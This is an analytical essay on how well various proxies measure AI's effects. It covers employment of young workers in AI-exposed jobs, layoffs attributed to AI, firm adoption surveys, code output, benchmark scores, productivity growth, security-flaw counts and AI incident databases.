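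They found no widespread job losses. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment at these firms grew by about 6% overall and 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. Dividing one by the other gives

0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81

so employment of young workers in exposed jobs was 19% below where it would have been if it had kept pace. The same calculation gave 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

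The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people into exposed jobs. Young workers in those jobs became less likely to leave or lose them, by at least as much as in the least exposed jobs. Base pay hardly diverged, although the data leave out bonuses and shares.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Claude records to separate occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks from those where it mostly assists them. Among the youngest workers, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower for each standard deviation increase in automation, but it was not significantly linked to assistance. They consider this their most direct evidence that AI is involved, since neither interest rates nor remote work would obviously produce the same pattern. However, the measure depends on who uses Claude, so it has all the problems described in the previous section.

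### The team's own checks

The next table shows how far employment growth for 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations lagged behind growth in the least exposed fifth, after the researchers adjusted for other differences between occupations. These estimates cover firms with records going back to 2018.

| Adjusted for | Gap in employment growth (percentage points) | 95% margin of error |
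|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 | ±7 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 | ±8 |
| Remote work | 15.2 | ±9 |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9.1 | ±10 |
| All three | 8.0 | ±11 |

Adjusting for education halves the gap, and the remaining gap is only borderline significant. The right figure depends on why education matters. Degrees teach written, standardised knowledge that AI reproduces well, so adjusting for education may remove part of AI's effect. But the pandemic disrupted students' education, and if that made graduates harder to employ, not adjusting for education would exaggerate AI's effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the two estimates as the ends of a range.

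Exposed occupations were also on a different path before ChatGPT. Employment of young workers in these jobs rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed jobs between 2018–19 and mid-2020, then fell by about 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the pandemic boom, and the other 17 took these jobs below their 2018–19 position. A return to normal would have ended in late 2022, so it can't explain the later decline, but a lasting change in office work other than AI could.

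Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was 13.2 points in the ADP data but only 2.2 points, indistinguishable from zero, in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. The two sources agree on professional, information and financial services, with gaps of 21 and 23 points. They disagree most about education, health and public administration, possibly in part because the survey's population weights changed. The ADP sample also includes only firms that existed throughout the period, so it misses young people who found jobs at new companies. The 19% figure therefore describes a particular group of mostly larger firms and should not be applied to the whole country.

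### Did the decline start too early?

The payroll data measure employment at these firms well, but only the exposure score links the falling employment to AI. That link is weak because the score also picks out office jobs, and office work changed after the pandemic for reasons besides AI.

In *Looking for the Ladder*, Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) attribute the fall in adverts for AI-exposed jobs to higher interest rates. The two Google economists examined 238 million US job adverts and found that those in the most exposed fifth of occupations peaked in March and April 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT's release. The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates that March. About 38% of workers in the most exposed occupations, but under 2% in the least exposed, are in information, finance and professional services, which they consider especially sensitive to borrowing costs. Adverts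 for exposed jobs had also fallen more sharply in early 2020, when generative AI could not have been the cause.

A general hiring freeze could look like a problem specific to the young. If an occupation with equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65 hires and dismisses nobody for a year, the 25-year-olds turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds arrive. The 22-to-25 group shrinks by a quarter, while people moving up from younger groups keep the older ones at the same size.

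A smaller but lasting cut in hiring would shrink the youngest group more slowly. If everyone joined at 22 and hiring fell permanently by 20%, the group would shrink by 5% of its original size each year for four years and then stop. A gap that was still widening in mid-2026 is therefore compatible with a single drop in hiring in 2022. If the gap keeps widening well beyond 2026, that explanation would also require a further fall in hiring.

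Brynjolfsson and colleagues have several answers. They found a similar divergence among 18- to 21-year-olds and in jobs that don't require a degree, where exposed and unexposed workers start at more similar ages. The gap remained when they left out technology firms or computer occupations, which counts against another explanation that Fortune (2026) reports, overhiring by technology companies. In earlier data, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI was on average less sensitive to interest rates than employment in other occupations. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to rates and barely exposed to AI. But those data predate 2020 and mainly reflect industries that produce goods, so they may be a poor guide to how the 2022 rate increases affected office work.

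Nearly half the fall in employment among young software engineers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023. Iscenko and Curto Millet think that was too soon for companies to have reorganised around a new chatbot. In a February 2026 reply, *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, Brynjolfsson and the Stanford team accepted that other factors probably explain at least some of this early fall. Once they allowed for changes affecting each firm as a whole, they found that the decline became significant only in 2024.

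This makes the case that AI caused the decline depend more on the estimates that compare workers within the same firm. Those estimates were the study's headline result in 2025, when they showed a decline of 13% and later 16%. In the August 2026 edition, they still point to a decline, but their precision varies between samples, and they changed when the researchers improved their data processing.

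### Remote work as a rival cause

Remote work, which became common only two years before ChatGPT appeared, could also discourage firms from hiring beginners. Beginners need supervision and learn from the people around them. One study found that software engineers who sat near their colleagues received 18% more feedback.

*The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) tested this explanation with data on 243 million new hires and 407 million job adverts in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. The hiring records came from online résumés, mainly on LinkedIn. In all four countries, the share of hires going to junior workers fell to roughly 8 to 11 percentage points below its 2019 level.

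The study measured exposure to AI with the 2023 ratings. It measured exposure to remote work by the share of an occupation's job adverts in 2021 and 2022 that offered at least one day a week at home or a similar arrangement. The two rankings have a correlation of 0.77. Software developers are near the top of both, and electricians are near the bottom.

Each kind of exposure, considered alone, predicts a similar decline in the junior share of hires. A difference of two standard deviations in exposure, roughly the gap between a carpenter and a financial analyst, is associated with a fall of about 5 percentage points by 2025. The results change when both kinds are included in the same calculation. The figures below are percentage-point changes in the junior share for a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure, averaged over 2023 to 2025.

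| | AI exposure | Remote-work exposure |
|---|---|---|
| By state and occupation, each alone | −1.34 | −1.69 |
| By state and occupation, both together | −0.41 | −1.42 |
| By firm and occupation, each alone | −1.59 | −1.88 |
| By firm and occupation, both together | −0.45 | −1.57 |

A standard formula shows where most of the AI effect went:

estimate for AI alone = estimate for AI with remote work included + ρ × estimate for remote work with AI included

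Here ρ is the correlation between the two scores in the data used for the estimate. The state figures imply a ρ of about 0.66, since −0.41 + 0.66 × (−1.42) is −1.35, within 0.01 of the published −1.34. On this reading, about two-thirds of the apparent effect of AI came from remote work.

However, when an analysis includes two overlapping proxies, it tends to attribute the effect to the one measured with less error. Lambert and Schindler simulated a world in which only AI mattered and its score was half noise, and found that the analysis wrongly attributed the effect to remote work in about 5% of runs. That is reassuring about random errors, but it does not rule out systematic errors in the AI ratings. The remote-work score also has the advantage of recording what employers actually offered.

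The remote-work estimate is less sensitive to unmeasured factors than the AI estimate, but such a factor could still account for the whole effect if it explained 4 to 8% of the remaining variation in both remote-work exposure and hiring. For AI exposure, 0.4 to 2% would be enough. Education is one candidate, because adjusting for it halved the AI gap in the payroll data, and Lambert and Schindler's main estimates don't make that adjustment.

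### Why the two studies disagree

When Brynjolfsson and colleagues added Lambert and Schindler's remote-work measure to their payroll data, the gap shrank only from 17.9 to 15.2 points. They also replicated the rival method as closely as they could, and AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of hires. Young workers had fallen behind even in exposed jobs that are hard to do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist.

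They suspect the disagreement comes from the data. Online résumés and payrolls cover different people, and the two teams define "junior" differently. Lambert and Schindler used a seniority label that the data company assigned from job titles and work histories, while the payroll team used age. A 35-year-old who changes careers may count as junior by the label but not by age.

The definition of seniority also matters when studies use job adverts. Iscenko and Curto Millet used Lightcast's own seniority categories and found that adverts for junior and senior roles in the most exposed occupations had fallen roughly in parallel. Lambert and Schindler also used Lightcast adverts, but relied on the years of experience that employers requested. They found that the share of adverts asking for three years or less had fallen more in exposed occupations.

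Lambert and Schindler also have evidence that does not rely on exposure scores alone. They matched firms with a similar mix of occupations and compared those that had advertised remote work in 2021 and 2022 with those that had not. The junior share of hires and the share of adverts open to less experienced applicants later fell by about 1 to 1.3 percentage points more at the firms that had advertised remote work.

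Even this adjustment may not separate the effects of remote work from those of AI. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* argues that remote work turned routine office tasks into something a machine could read. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research suggesting firms that adopted remote work were later more likely to adopt AI. If remote work led some firms to adopt AI, adjusting for remote work would remove part of AI's real effect.

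To settle the question, researchers would need to link payroll records by age and occupation to the dates when each firm adopted AI and remote work. They could then study firms that adopted only one. Lambert and Schindler had no large-scale measure of AI adoption, and the payroll team could not add one because ADP's records don't identify firms, so it compared states instead. Employment of the most exposed young workers fell by about 19% in the states where people use Claude most and fell least in the states where people use it least, but these groups of states may also differ in remote work.

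Humlum and Vestergaard came closer to the ideal by linking surveys of AI adoption in Denmark to official employment records. They found little effect on earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's release. Iscenko and Curto Millet note that the Danish study also found a decline in early-career employment but did not attribute it to AI. Adoption data also have a weakness, because firms choose whether to use AI, and a firm that is already growing may be more willing to pay for it.

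### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

Some employers give AI as the reason for a layoff. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a company that helps dismissed workers find new jobs, counts the job cuts that US employers announce and sorts them by the reason given. Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, reports a total of 692,510 cuts for January to November 2026, 41% lower than a year earlier. Employers attributed 142,393 of these cuts, or 21%, to AI, according to CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese summary of the figures.

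The table combines that summary with earlier totals from Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026). The figures for 2023–24 and for August to October come from subtraction.

| Period | Cuts attributed to AI | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 and 2024 | 16,989 | about 700 |
| 2025 | 54,836 | 4,570 |
| January to July 2026 | 112,713 | 16,102 |
| August to October 2026 | 8,688 | 2,896 |
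| November 2026 | 20,992 | 20,992 |

The count fell by four-fifths in August and rose sevenfold in November. AI's ability to replace workers can't have changed that much in those months, so the swings more likely came from a few large announcements. Consumer products companies announced 16,807 cuts in November, their highest monthly total since at least 2012. That month Procter & Gamble said it would use automation to shrink its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30% by 2030. If the count includes such a plan in full, it records four years of job cuts in a single month.

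AI's share of announced cuts is also misleading. It rose from about 5% in the first 11 months of 2025 to 21% in the same months of 2026, partly because employers announced fewer cuts for other reasons. Government job cuts fell by 92%, which accounts for more than half the drop in the total. If employers had blamed AI for as many cuts as the year before, its share would still have risen to about 9%.

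Employers decide what counts as an AI layoff, and the publication Human Resources Director notes that the tally is not an independent measure of cause. A company that attributes layoffs to AI may mean that software already does the work, or only that it expects software to do it later. Brookings, a Washington research institute, says that chief executives face pressure to show they are using AI, and that blaming AI makes them look better than admitting they hired too many people after the pandemic. This is a good reason to suspect that companies over-report AI layoffs, but it does not show by how much. An economist at Lightcast told Human Resources Director that the labour data show no sign of AI replacing workers on a large scale.

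Layoff announcements may also under-report job loss. A company that stops recruiting graduates has no layoff to announce, and the payroll study found that the change for young workers was almost entirely in hiring. A count of layoffs could therefore stay at zero while entry-level jobs disappeared. Layoffs may still matter for some groups, since Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite suggestive evidence from California of higher layoff rates among college-educated workers in exposed jobs.

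Official layoff notices offer a partial check on Challenger's count, which depends on what companies choose to announce. US law requires larger employers to give advance notice of mass layoffs, and in 2025 New York added a question about automation to its form, so every employer that files the form is asked the same question. Employers still supply the answer, and they may be less eager to mention automation to a labour department than to investors.

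Researchers could later use payroll records to test companies' claims that AI caused their layoffs. If a company refills the same posts within a year, or moves them to a cheaper location, its claim was probably wrong. If the posts stay empty and output holds up, the claim is more believable, but researchers would still need to compare the company with similar ones that did not adopt AI.

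## Adoption surveys, code output and test scores as signs of economic gain

AI may raise workers' productivity, which is usually measured as output per hour worked. That measure covers the whole economy and does not show how much of any change comes from AI. Analysts therefore watch three earlier signs: how many firms use AI, how much code programmers write with it, and how well AI models score on tests. All three have risen quickly, but growth in US output per hour has barely changed.

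### Counting the firms that use AI

The main US source is the Business Trends and Outlook Survey, in which the Census Bureau asks firms every two weeks whether they have recently used AI. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, compared it with one survey of workers and one of business executives. Goldschlag, in *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI*, added more sources and found 2025 estimates ranging from 9% to 78% of businesses. The table also includes a figure from *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which draws on extra questions the Census Bureau asked that winter.

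| Source | What it counts | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census survey, old wording | Firms using AI to produce goods or services | Autumn 2025 | 10% |
| Census survey, new wording | Firms using AI in any business function | December 2025 | 18% |
| Census extra questions | The same, weighted by number of employees | November 2025 to January 2026 | 32% |
| Worker survey | Workers using generative AI in their jobs | November 2025 | 41% |
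| Ramp, an expense-management company | Customers paying for AI products | February 2026 | 48% |
| Executive survey | Workers whose firms use large language models | November 2025 | 54% |
| Executive survey | Workers whose firms use any AI technology | November 2025 | 78% |

Much of the spread in adoption estimates comes from whether a source counts firms that use AI, workers at those firms, or workers who use AI themselves. An economy might have nine firms with 5 employees each and one with 200. If only the large firm uses AI, and half its staff use it, then 10% of firms use AI, 82% of workers are at a firm that uses it (200 / 245), and 41% of workers use it themselves (100 / 245). US employment is also concentrated in large firms. Those with at least 250 employees are 0.9% of firms but have 56% of the workers, and they are the most likely to use AI.

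Weighting does not explain everything. A worker who uses AI at work is by definition at a firm where someone uses it, so the employment-weighted share of firms using AI should be higher than the share of workers using it. In the Census data, the firm share is only 32%, compared with 41% of workers. The two surveys cover somewhat different workers, and a firm's respondent may not know what colleagues do. Allen also suggests that firms may take the Census question to mean substantial use. The executive survey may overstate AI use, because senior leaders may feel pressure to report it. It also counts technologies such as robotics and autonomous vehicles.

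### Why the two Census series don't join

Until October 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a firm used AI "in producing goods or services". In November it began asking about use in "any of its business functions", and the reported adoption rate jumped from about 10% to 17%. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) attributes the jump to uses the old question missed, such as marketing and administration, rather than to a surge in adoption.

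An analyst who joined the two series would see the rate triple in little more than a year, from under 6% in September 2024 to 17%. Under the old wording alone, it rose by 68% in the year to September 2025. Multiplying all the older figures by 1.7 might seem to remove the break, but the size of the jump varied too much between industries. When the wording changed, the rate rose by 47% in professional services, from about 23% to 33%, and by 159% in manufacturing, from about 5% to 12%. Multiplying by 1.7 would give 38% for professional services, which is too high, and 8% for manufacturing, which is too low. The right multiplier may also have changed over time as firms found new uses for AI.

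Another possible conversion comes from a European survey that measures AI use both for any purpose and for production. The first figure is on average five times the second. The St. Louis Fed's economists used this relationship to project that 34% of US firms were using AI for any purpose in early 2025. The same method gives 45% for October 2025, but the new Census question yielded only 17% a month later. One likely reason is that the European survey lists eight specific technologies, which may remind firms of uses they would otherwise forget. Like the elasticity that economists borrowed for India's night lights, the European ratio gave a poor estimate when applied elsewhere.

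To link the series properly, the Census Bureau would have needed to ask comparable firms both questions at the same time, much as researchers used the overlap between two satellites to connect their night-light records. That winter the Bureau asked extra questions that separated producing goods from providing services, but they covered the previous six months instead of two weeks. For now, researchers can use each series to follow growth but not to compare levels across the break. The new series stayed between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

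Even a consistent series would measure the gain poorly, because a firm counts as a user whether one employee drafts emails with AI or the whole company depends on it. Once a firm reports using AI, the measure is saturated for that firm, and its use can grow a hundredfold without changing the adoption rate. Of the firms in the Census data that use AI, 57% use it in three or fewer business functions. In the worker survey, 41% used generative AI at work, but only 12% had done so daily in the previous week. Coyle and Poquiz (2025), in *Making AI Count*, note that most such surveys record whether firms use AI but not how much or what kind they buy. Goldschlag reports that about nine in ten firms in the executive survey saw no effect from AI on their employment or productivity over the previous three years.

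### A company that ordered twice the output

Counts of programmers' work measure activity more directly. Many companies track pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code that colleagues review before merging them into the main version. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

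The order itself changed little. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept growing with use. Compared with colleagues in the same month, developers produced about 1.5 times as much as before, so AI's contribution lies between a 1.5-fold increase and the full doubling. The exact size is uncertain, since two alternative methods put the average gain from adoption at only 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero, though He and colleagues argue that these methods understate a gain that grows over time.

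A target gives people a reason to raise the number without doing more useful work, a problem known as Goodhart's law. AI makes this easier. As with the phone users who change their habits to qualify for aid, the distortion is inversely proportional to the effort needed to change the measured behaviour. If AI cuts the effort of producing an extra pull request to a tenth, the same reward produces ten times the distortion.

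He and colleagues looked for gaming in four ways and did not find it:

- The rise followed each developer's adoption of AI, not the date of the order.
- Developers had not simply split their work into smaller pieces. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61.
- The extra work was not mostly routine. Pull requests for new features rose faster than the total, and so did those for bug fixes.
- Longer hours explained at most a fifth of the gain. Developers were active on about one more day a month.

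These checks are strong evidence against splitting but weaker evidence against padding, because AI makes both long and short changes easy to write. Gaming that relies on AI would also begin when a developer adopts it and grow with use, which is the pattern the researchers observed. They acknowledge that the main alternative explanation is that developers began responding to the target exactly when they adopted AI. They also could not tell whether the additional bug fixes repaired old mistakes or new ones made by AI.

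The meaning of a merged pull request changed even though nobody cheated. The share that a human had reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. Automated reviews rose from 19% to 84%. The company did not reverse changes more often than before, so there is no sign of a sudden drop in quality, but slower damage to the code could take longer to show up. Between July 2025 and April 2026, spending on the main AI tool rose about twentyfold per developer, while pull requests rose 1.7-fold. The company's chosen measure did not track review or cost.

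### Much more code, slightly more software

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed software from the first lines of code to the finished product, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. The table shows the combined effect of adopting three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work on their own. The last column divides the growth in releases, the packaged versions that developers publish, by the growth in each activity.

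| What the researchers counted | Level after adopting AI (before = 1) | Releases per unit of activity (before = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 | 0.08 |
| Files changed | 3.9 | 0.33 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 | 0.46 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 | 0.52 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 | 0.87 |
| Releases | 1.3 | 1 |

Estimating output of finished software from commits at the old ratio would show a rise of 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. There are now about half as many releases per pull request as before, and about a twelfth as many per line of code. These ratios are averages for GitHub developers, so using them to convert the software company's pull requests into releases would again mean applying a conversion rate measured elsewhere.

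Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by the stages of work that still depend on people. Somebody has to review the code, combine it with other changes and decide whether it is ready. In their model, each stage combines the work from the previous stage, A, with human effort, H. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between the two is 0.25, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. If we assume for illustration that both matter equally, the formula is

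output = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

Suppose A and H both start at 1. If AI doubles A while human effort stays the same, output rises by 21%. If AI raises A tenfold, output rises by 26%, and an unlimited supply of code would add almost nothing more. This is the reverse of saturation, because the proxy keeps rising after the target has almost stopped rising.

Software has value only if people use it, so the number of releases is also only a proxy for economic gain. On three of four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by downloads or number of ratings, has not risen on any of the four. The new apps may be of low quality, or people may need longer to find them, and the data fit either explanation. The data also leave out software that companies build for themselves or sell to other businesses. The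 company that doubled its pull requests sells to businesses, so these figures do not show that its additional code was worthless.

### Test scores that run out of room

Scores on AI tests have risen even faster than code output. On the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects, the best agent's score rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months. On ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test launched by the ARC Prize Foundation in March 2026, leading models at first scored under 1%, although people could solve every task. In November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%, a result that ARC Prize verified and Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). That run used a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. The same model scored 70.3% on the standard setup, so the adapted setup accounted for almost 30 points.

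A test can measure progress only between its floor and its ceiling. Suppose all its tasks are equally hard, and a model with ability a solves a task of difficulty d with probability

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − d)))

If ability rises in equal steps from 5 below the tasks' difficulty to 5 above it, the score goes from 0.7% to 8%, 50%, 92% and 99.3%. Progress looks slow, then fast, then slow again, although ability rose steadily. A jump from 1% to nearly 100% therefore partly reflects how similar the tasks are in difficulty. Once several models score 100%, the test no longer shows differences in their ability.

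Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, note that AI models quickly saturated standardised tests such as the bar exam, and then harder tests written for experts. They suggest also tracking the length of tasks AI can complete, measured by how long a human expert would need. This measure, from the evaluation group METR, has no fixed upper limit because researchers can add longer tasks, but it mainly covers software and machine learning. Soto and colleagues add that it measures what is technically possible and doesn't show whether a use of AI is worth paying for.

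The Remote Labor Index is still well below its ceiling and uses work that clients actually bought, so it is closer to economic value than a reasoning puzzle. But much still lies between a score and a gain in output. As a rough calculation,

gain = share of work of this kind × share AI can do × share of that which firms hand over × saving on each job

Suppose that such projects make up 5% of the economy's work, AI can do 41.3% of them, firms hand over a tenth of those, and each one costs half as much as before. The gain is 0.05 × 0.413 × 0.1 × 0.5, or about 0.1% of output. If firms still handed over a tenth, a perfect score would raise the gain only to 0.25%. Companies also have to fit AI into their own systems, and many will choose a cheaper model than the top scorer. In Anthropic's results, Claude Opus 5.5, the model it recommends for most coding and knowledge work, scored about 21%, roughly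 half the top score.

### Two very different growth rates

US nonfarm business output per hour grew by 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Growth was similar in the year to the second quarter, at 2.2% in the bureau's *Productivity and Costs* (2026), and in the year to the third quarter of 2025, at 1.9% in the bureau's first estimate. Quarterly growth varies much more. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Jumps 4.9% in Third Quarter 2026* (2026) reports annualized growth of 1.4% in the second quarter of 2026 and 4.9% in the third. The 4.9% estimate came out in December, after the 2.1% figure, so the bureau may revise the 2.1% figure.

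Korinek and McKelvey (2026) estimated the size of the AI economy in *Where is AI in GDP statistics?*, written for the Peterson Institute, a Washington research centre. It was about $250 billion in 2025, less than 1% of US GDP, but was growing by roughly 2,600% a year after adjusting for quality. Their method, explained in *Measuring the AI Economy* (2026), was to start with estimates of how much electricity AI data centres use, work out how many hours the chips must have run, and multiply by the price of renting each kind of chip. This gave spending on AI computing of $90 billion in 2024 and $219 billion in 2025, a 2.4-fold rise.

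The rest of the growth comes from falling prices. Korinek and McKelvey tracked the cheapest model available at each level of test performance and found that the price per unit of text fell by about 97% a year. Newer models write longer answers, and after allowing for this the price fell by 94%. For the half of computing that they assume goes to answering users' requests,

growth in output = growth in spending / remaining price = 2.4 / 0.06 ≈ 40

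so AI companies produced about 40 times as much as the year before. Statistical agencies treat quality-adjusted price falls of even 20 to 30% a year as unusual. With a fall of 25%, output would have grown only 3.2-fold (2.4 / 0.75) on exactly the same spending.

The estimate therefore has the same weaknesses as test scores. If a cheap new model matches an older one on a test but does worse on real work, the price of useful work has fallen by less than 94%. Korinek and McKelvey acknowledge that the link between scores and economic value is uncertain. Their figure also measures what AI companies produce rather than what customers gain. When the software company spent far more on AI for each pull request, the extra computing would have counted as more AI output whether or not it led to better software.

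### Has the gain gone unmeasured or not arrived?

One possible explanation for the gap is that official statistics miss much of AI's benefit. Coyle and Poquiz point out that only about 15.5 million of ChatGPT's roughly 400 million weekly users were paying for its standard plan in 2025. Someone who plans a holiday with the free version may benefit a great deal, but the national accounts record no sale. Statisticians also struggle to measure services because they often infer output from revenue. Suppose a law firm sells 100 contracts at $1,000 each, then uses AI to sell 150 at $500. It produces 50% more, but its revenue falls from $100,000 to $75,000. If the official price index misses the price cut, measured output falls by 25%.

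Korinek and McKelvey add that most AI services are inputs to other firms' products, so statisticians leave them out when calculating GDP. This obscures the AI industry, but not necessarily the gains from using AI. If a drug company uses AI to make more medicine with the same staff, the additional medicine still counts. A gain is missing from GDP only if the final product is free or statisticians misjudge its price or quality.

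The other reading is that most of the gain has not yet arrived. Firms may need years to reorganise around a new technology, and output can fall while they do. Goldschlag cites a study of US manufacturers in which productivity dropped after firms adopted AI and rose only later. Soto and colleagues found that productivity has grown faster in industries more exposed to AI, but the trends have been fairly steady over time, with no clear break to suggest AI was the cause.

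A real gain could also be too small to stand out. Goldschlag cites a late-2024 estimate that generative AI saved workers time equal to 1.4% of all working hours. If they had used all that time to produce more output, it would have raised productivity by about 1.4%. Spread over two years, that is 0.7 percentage points a year, and nobody knows whether growth without AI would have been 2.1% or 1.4%.

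Software offers the best evidence on whether the gain has yet to arrive or official statistics are missing it, because AI is most advanced there and releases and downloads can be counted without a price index. The large rise in coding came with only a small rise in releases and no rise in total use of new apps. This suggests that much of the gain has yet to arrive, at least in software sold to the public. For other industries, researchers could link firms' answers to the Census Bureau's adoption questions with records of how much they produce, such as the number of contracts drafted or insurance claims settled. If these counts rose faster at firms that adopted AI than at similar firms that did not, while measured productivity stayed the same, the official statistics would be missing a real gain.

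## Incident counts and loneliness surveys as signs of social harm

Governments also want early warning of harm from AI. Most available signs are either counts of problems, such as security flaws and AI failures, or surveys of how people feel. A count can rise because harm has grown, because more people are looking for it, or because a new law requires it to be reported. A survey can find that lonely people use AI without showing that AI made them lonely.

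### More flaws, or more flaws found

Companies and researchers record software security flaws in a public catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). The security firm VulnCheck counted 100,222 new entries in 2026 by 13 November, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026), a German news report. A separate tracker had 97,664 entries for 2026 by the next morning, more than double its 48,150 for all of 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes "a majority of what we're seeing" to AI-assisted searching.

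The number of entries depends on three things:

entries = flaws in existence × share found × share recorded

AI could be increasing the number of flaws in existence, since programmers now write far more code with it, but most of the evidence points to the other two terms. Hinton reports in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (2026) that Microsoft published about 100 flaws a month before June and 1,415 in October. Its software can't have become fourteen times as faulty in a few months. Security researchers at Cisco Talos think AI is working through old code, and they expect the surge to level off when it has finished. Suppose old code contains 10,000 unknown flaws and AI raises the share found in a year from 5% to 10%. Entries double from 500 to 1,000 although the software is no worse than before, and it becomes safer once its makers fix the extra 500 flaws.

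The way flaws are recorded has changed too. GitHub and VulnCheck have expanded their cataloguing and added old flaws that nobody had entered, according to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026). The CVE programme has also allowed more organisations to issue entries, which partly explains the growth, according to the public tracker Zero Day Clock.

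Nobody has measured AI's share of the surge directly. In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, Garrity (2026), also of VulnCheck, found 1,061 flaws that their finders or outside trackers had attributed to AI-assisted discovery, equal to about 3% of all flaws published in the first half of the year. Finders don't have to name their tools, so the true share is probably much higher, but the claim that it is "a majority" is an informed guess.

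### What a steady share means

VulnCheck also keeps a list of flaws that attackers have used. It added 1,363 in 2026 up to mid-November, or about 1.4% of the number published. According to VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026), the share was also 1.4% in the first half of the year, down from 1.9% a year earlier. It was 2.7% in late 2023.

A steady share of a growing number of published flaws still means more attacks. VulnCheck added 495 flaws to its list in the first half of 2026, which leaves about 870 for the following four and a half months. If it counted both periods the same way, additions rose from about 80 a month to more than 190. The share hardly moved because the number of published flaws grew about as fast.

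Other lists of exploited flaws are much shorter but have also grown. The figures in the table come from VulnCheck (2026), KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) and Greig (2026), in *Google*.

| Who keeps the list | Exploited flaws, 2025 | Exploited flaws, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck | 884 | 1,363 by 13 November |
| US cybersecurity agency (CISA) | 224 by late November | 324 by 27 November |
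| Google | 127 | 141 by the end of August |

The 1.4% is also not the chance that attackers will use a newly published flaw. VulnCheck divides the flaws it adds to its list in a period by the flaws published in the same period, and these are largely different flaws. Fewer than half of those it added in 2025 had 2025 identifiers. The delay makes the ratio fall whenever publication speeds up. Suppose attackers eventually use 2% of all flaws, half of them in the six months of publication and half in the next six. With 1,000 flaws published every six months, they start using 10 new ones and 10 older ones, and the ratio is 2%. If publication doubles to 2,000, they start using 20 new ones and 10 older ones, and the ratio falls to

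30 / 2,000 = 1.5%

although each flaw is as dangerous as before. The typical age of an exploited flaw also falls, because two-thirds of them are now new instead of half. That may explain part of another finding by Garrity, that the median time from publication to known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in early 2026.

A better method is to follow each batch of flaws for a fixed time after publication. When Garrity did this, about 200 flaws from the first half of 2026 reached the list within 31 days, compared with 194 in 2025 and 196 in 2024. This is good evidence that the extra discoveries had not yet led to more early attacks. But the figures stop in June, before the list began to grow faster, so repeating the calculation for the autumn would be more useful than another total.

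Even a list of exploited flaws depends on someone noticing the attacks. In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck saw attackers use 61 flaws against its decoy computers, and only 12 of those were on the US government's list. Each flaw also counts once, whether attackers used it against one company or a million. To measure harm, a government could track the number of break-ins at a fixed sample of organisations. Newly published flaws would affect that figure only if attackers used them.

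### How an AI failure becomes a database entry

Public databases of AI incidents rely mainly on the press. The AI Incident Database collects reports that volunteers submit, mostly news stories, and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor gathers global news in nearly real time. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes six filters that a harm must pass to be included. Someone must be able to detect the harm, recognise AI as the cause, record it and report it. The database must then pick up the report and judge that it fits its definition. Events that nobody links to AI are therefore left out, just as counts of AI layoffs leave out those that employers don't attribute to AI.

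Because a harm must pass every filter, small changes multiply. If 80% of harms pass each one, the database records

0.8⁶ = 26%

of them. If the pass rate rises to 90%, it records 53%, and the count doubles with no change in harm.

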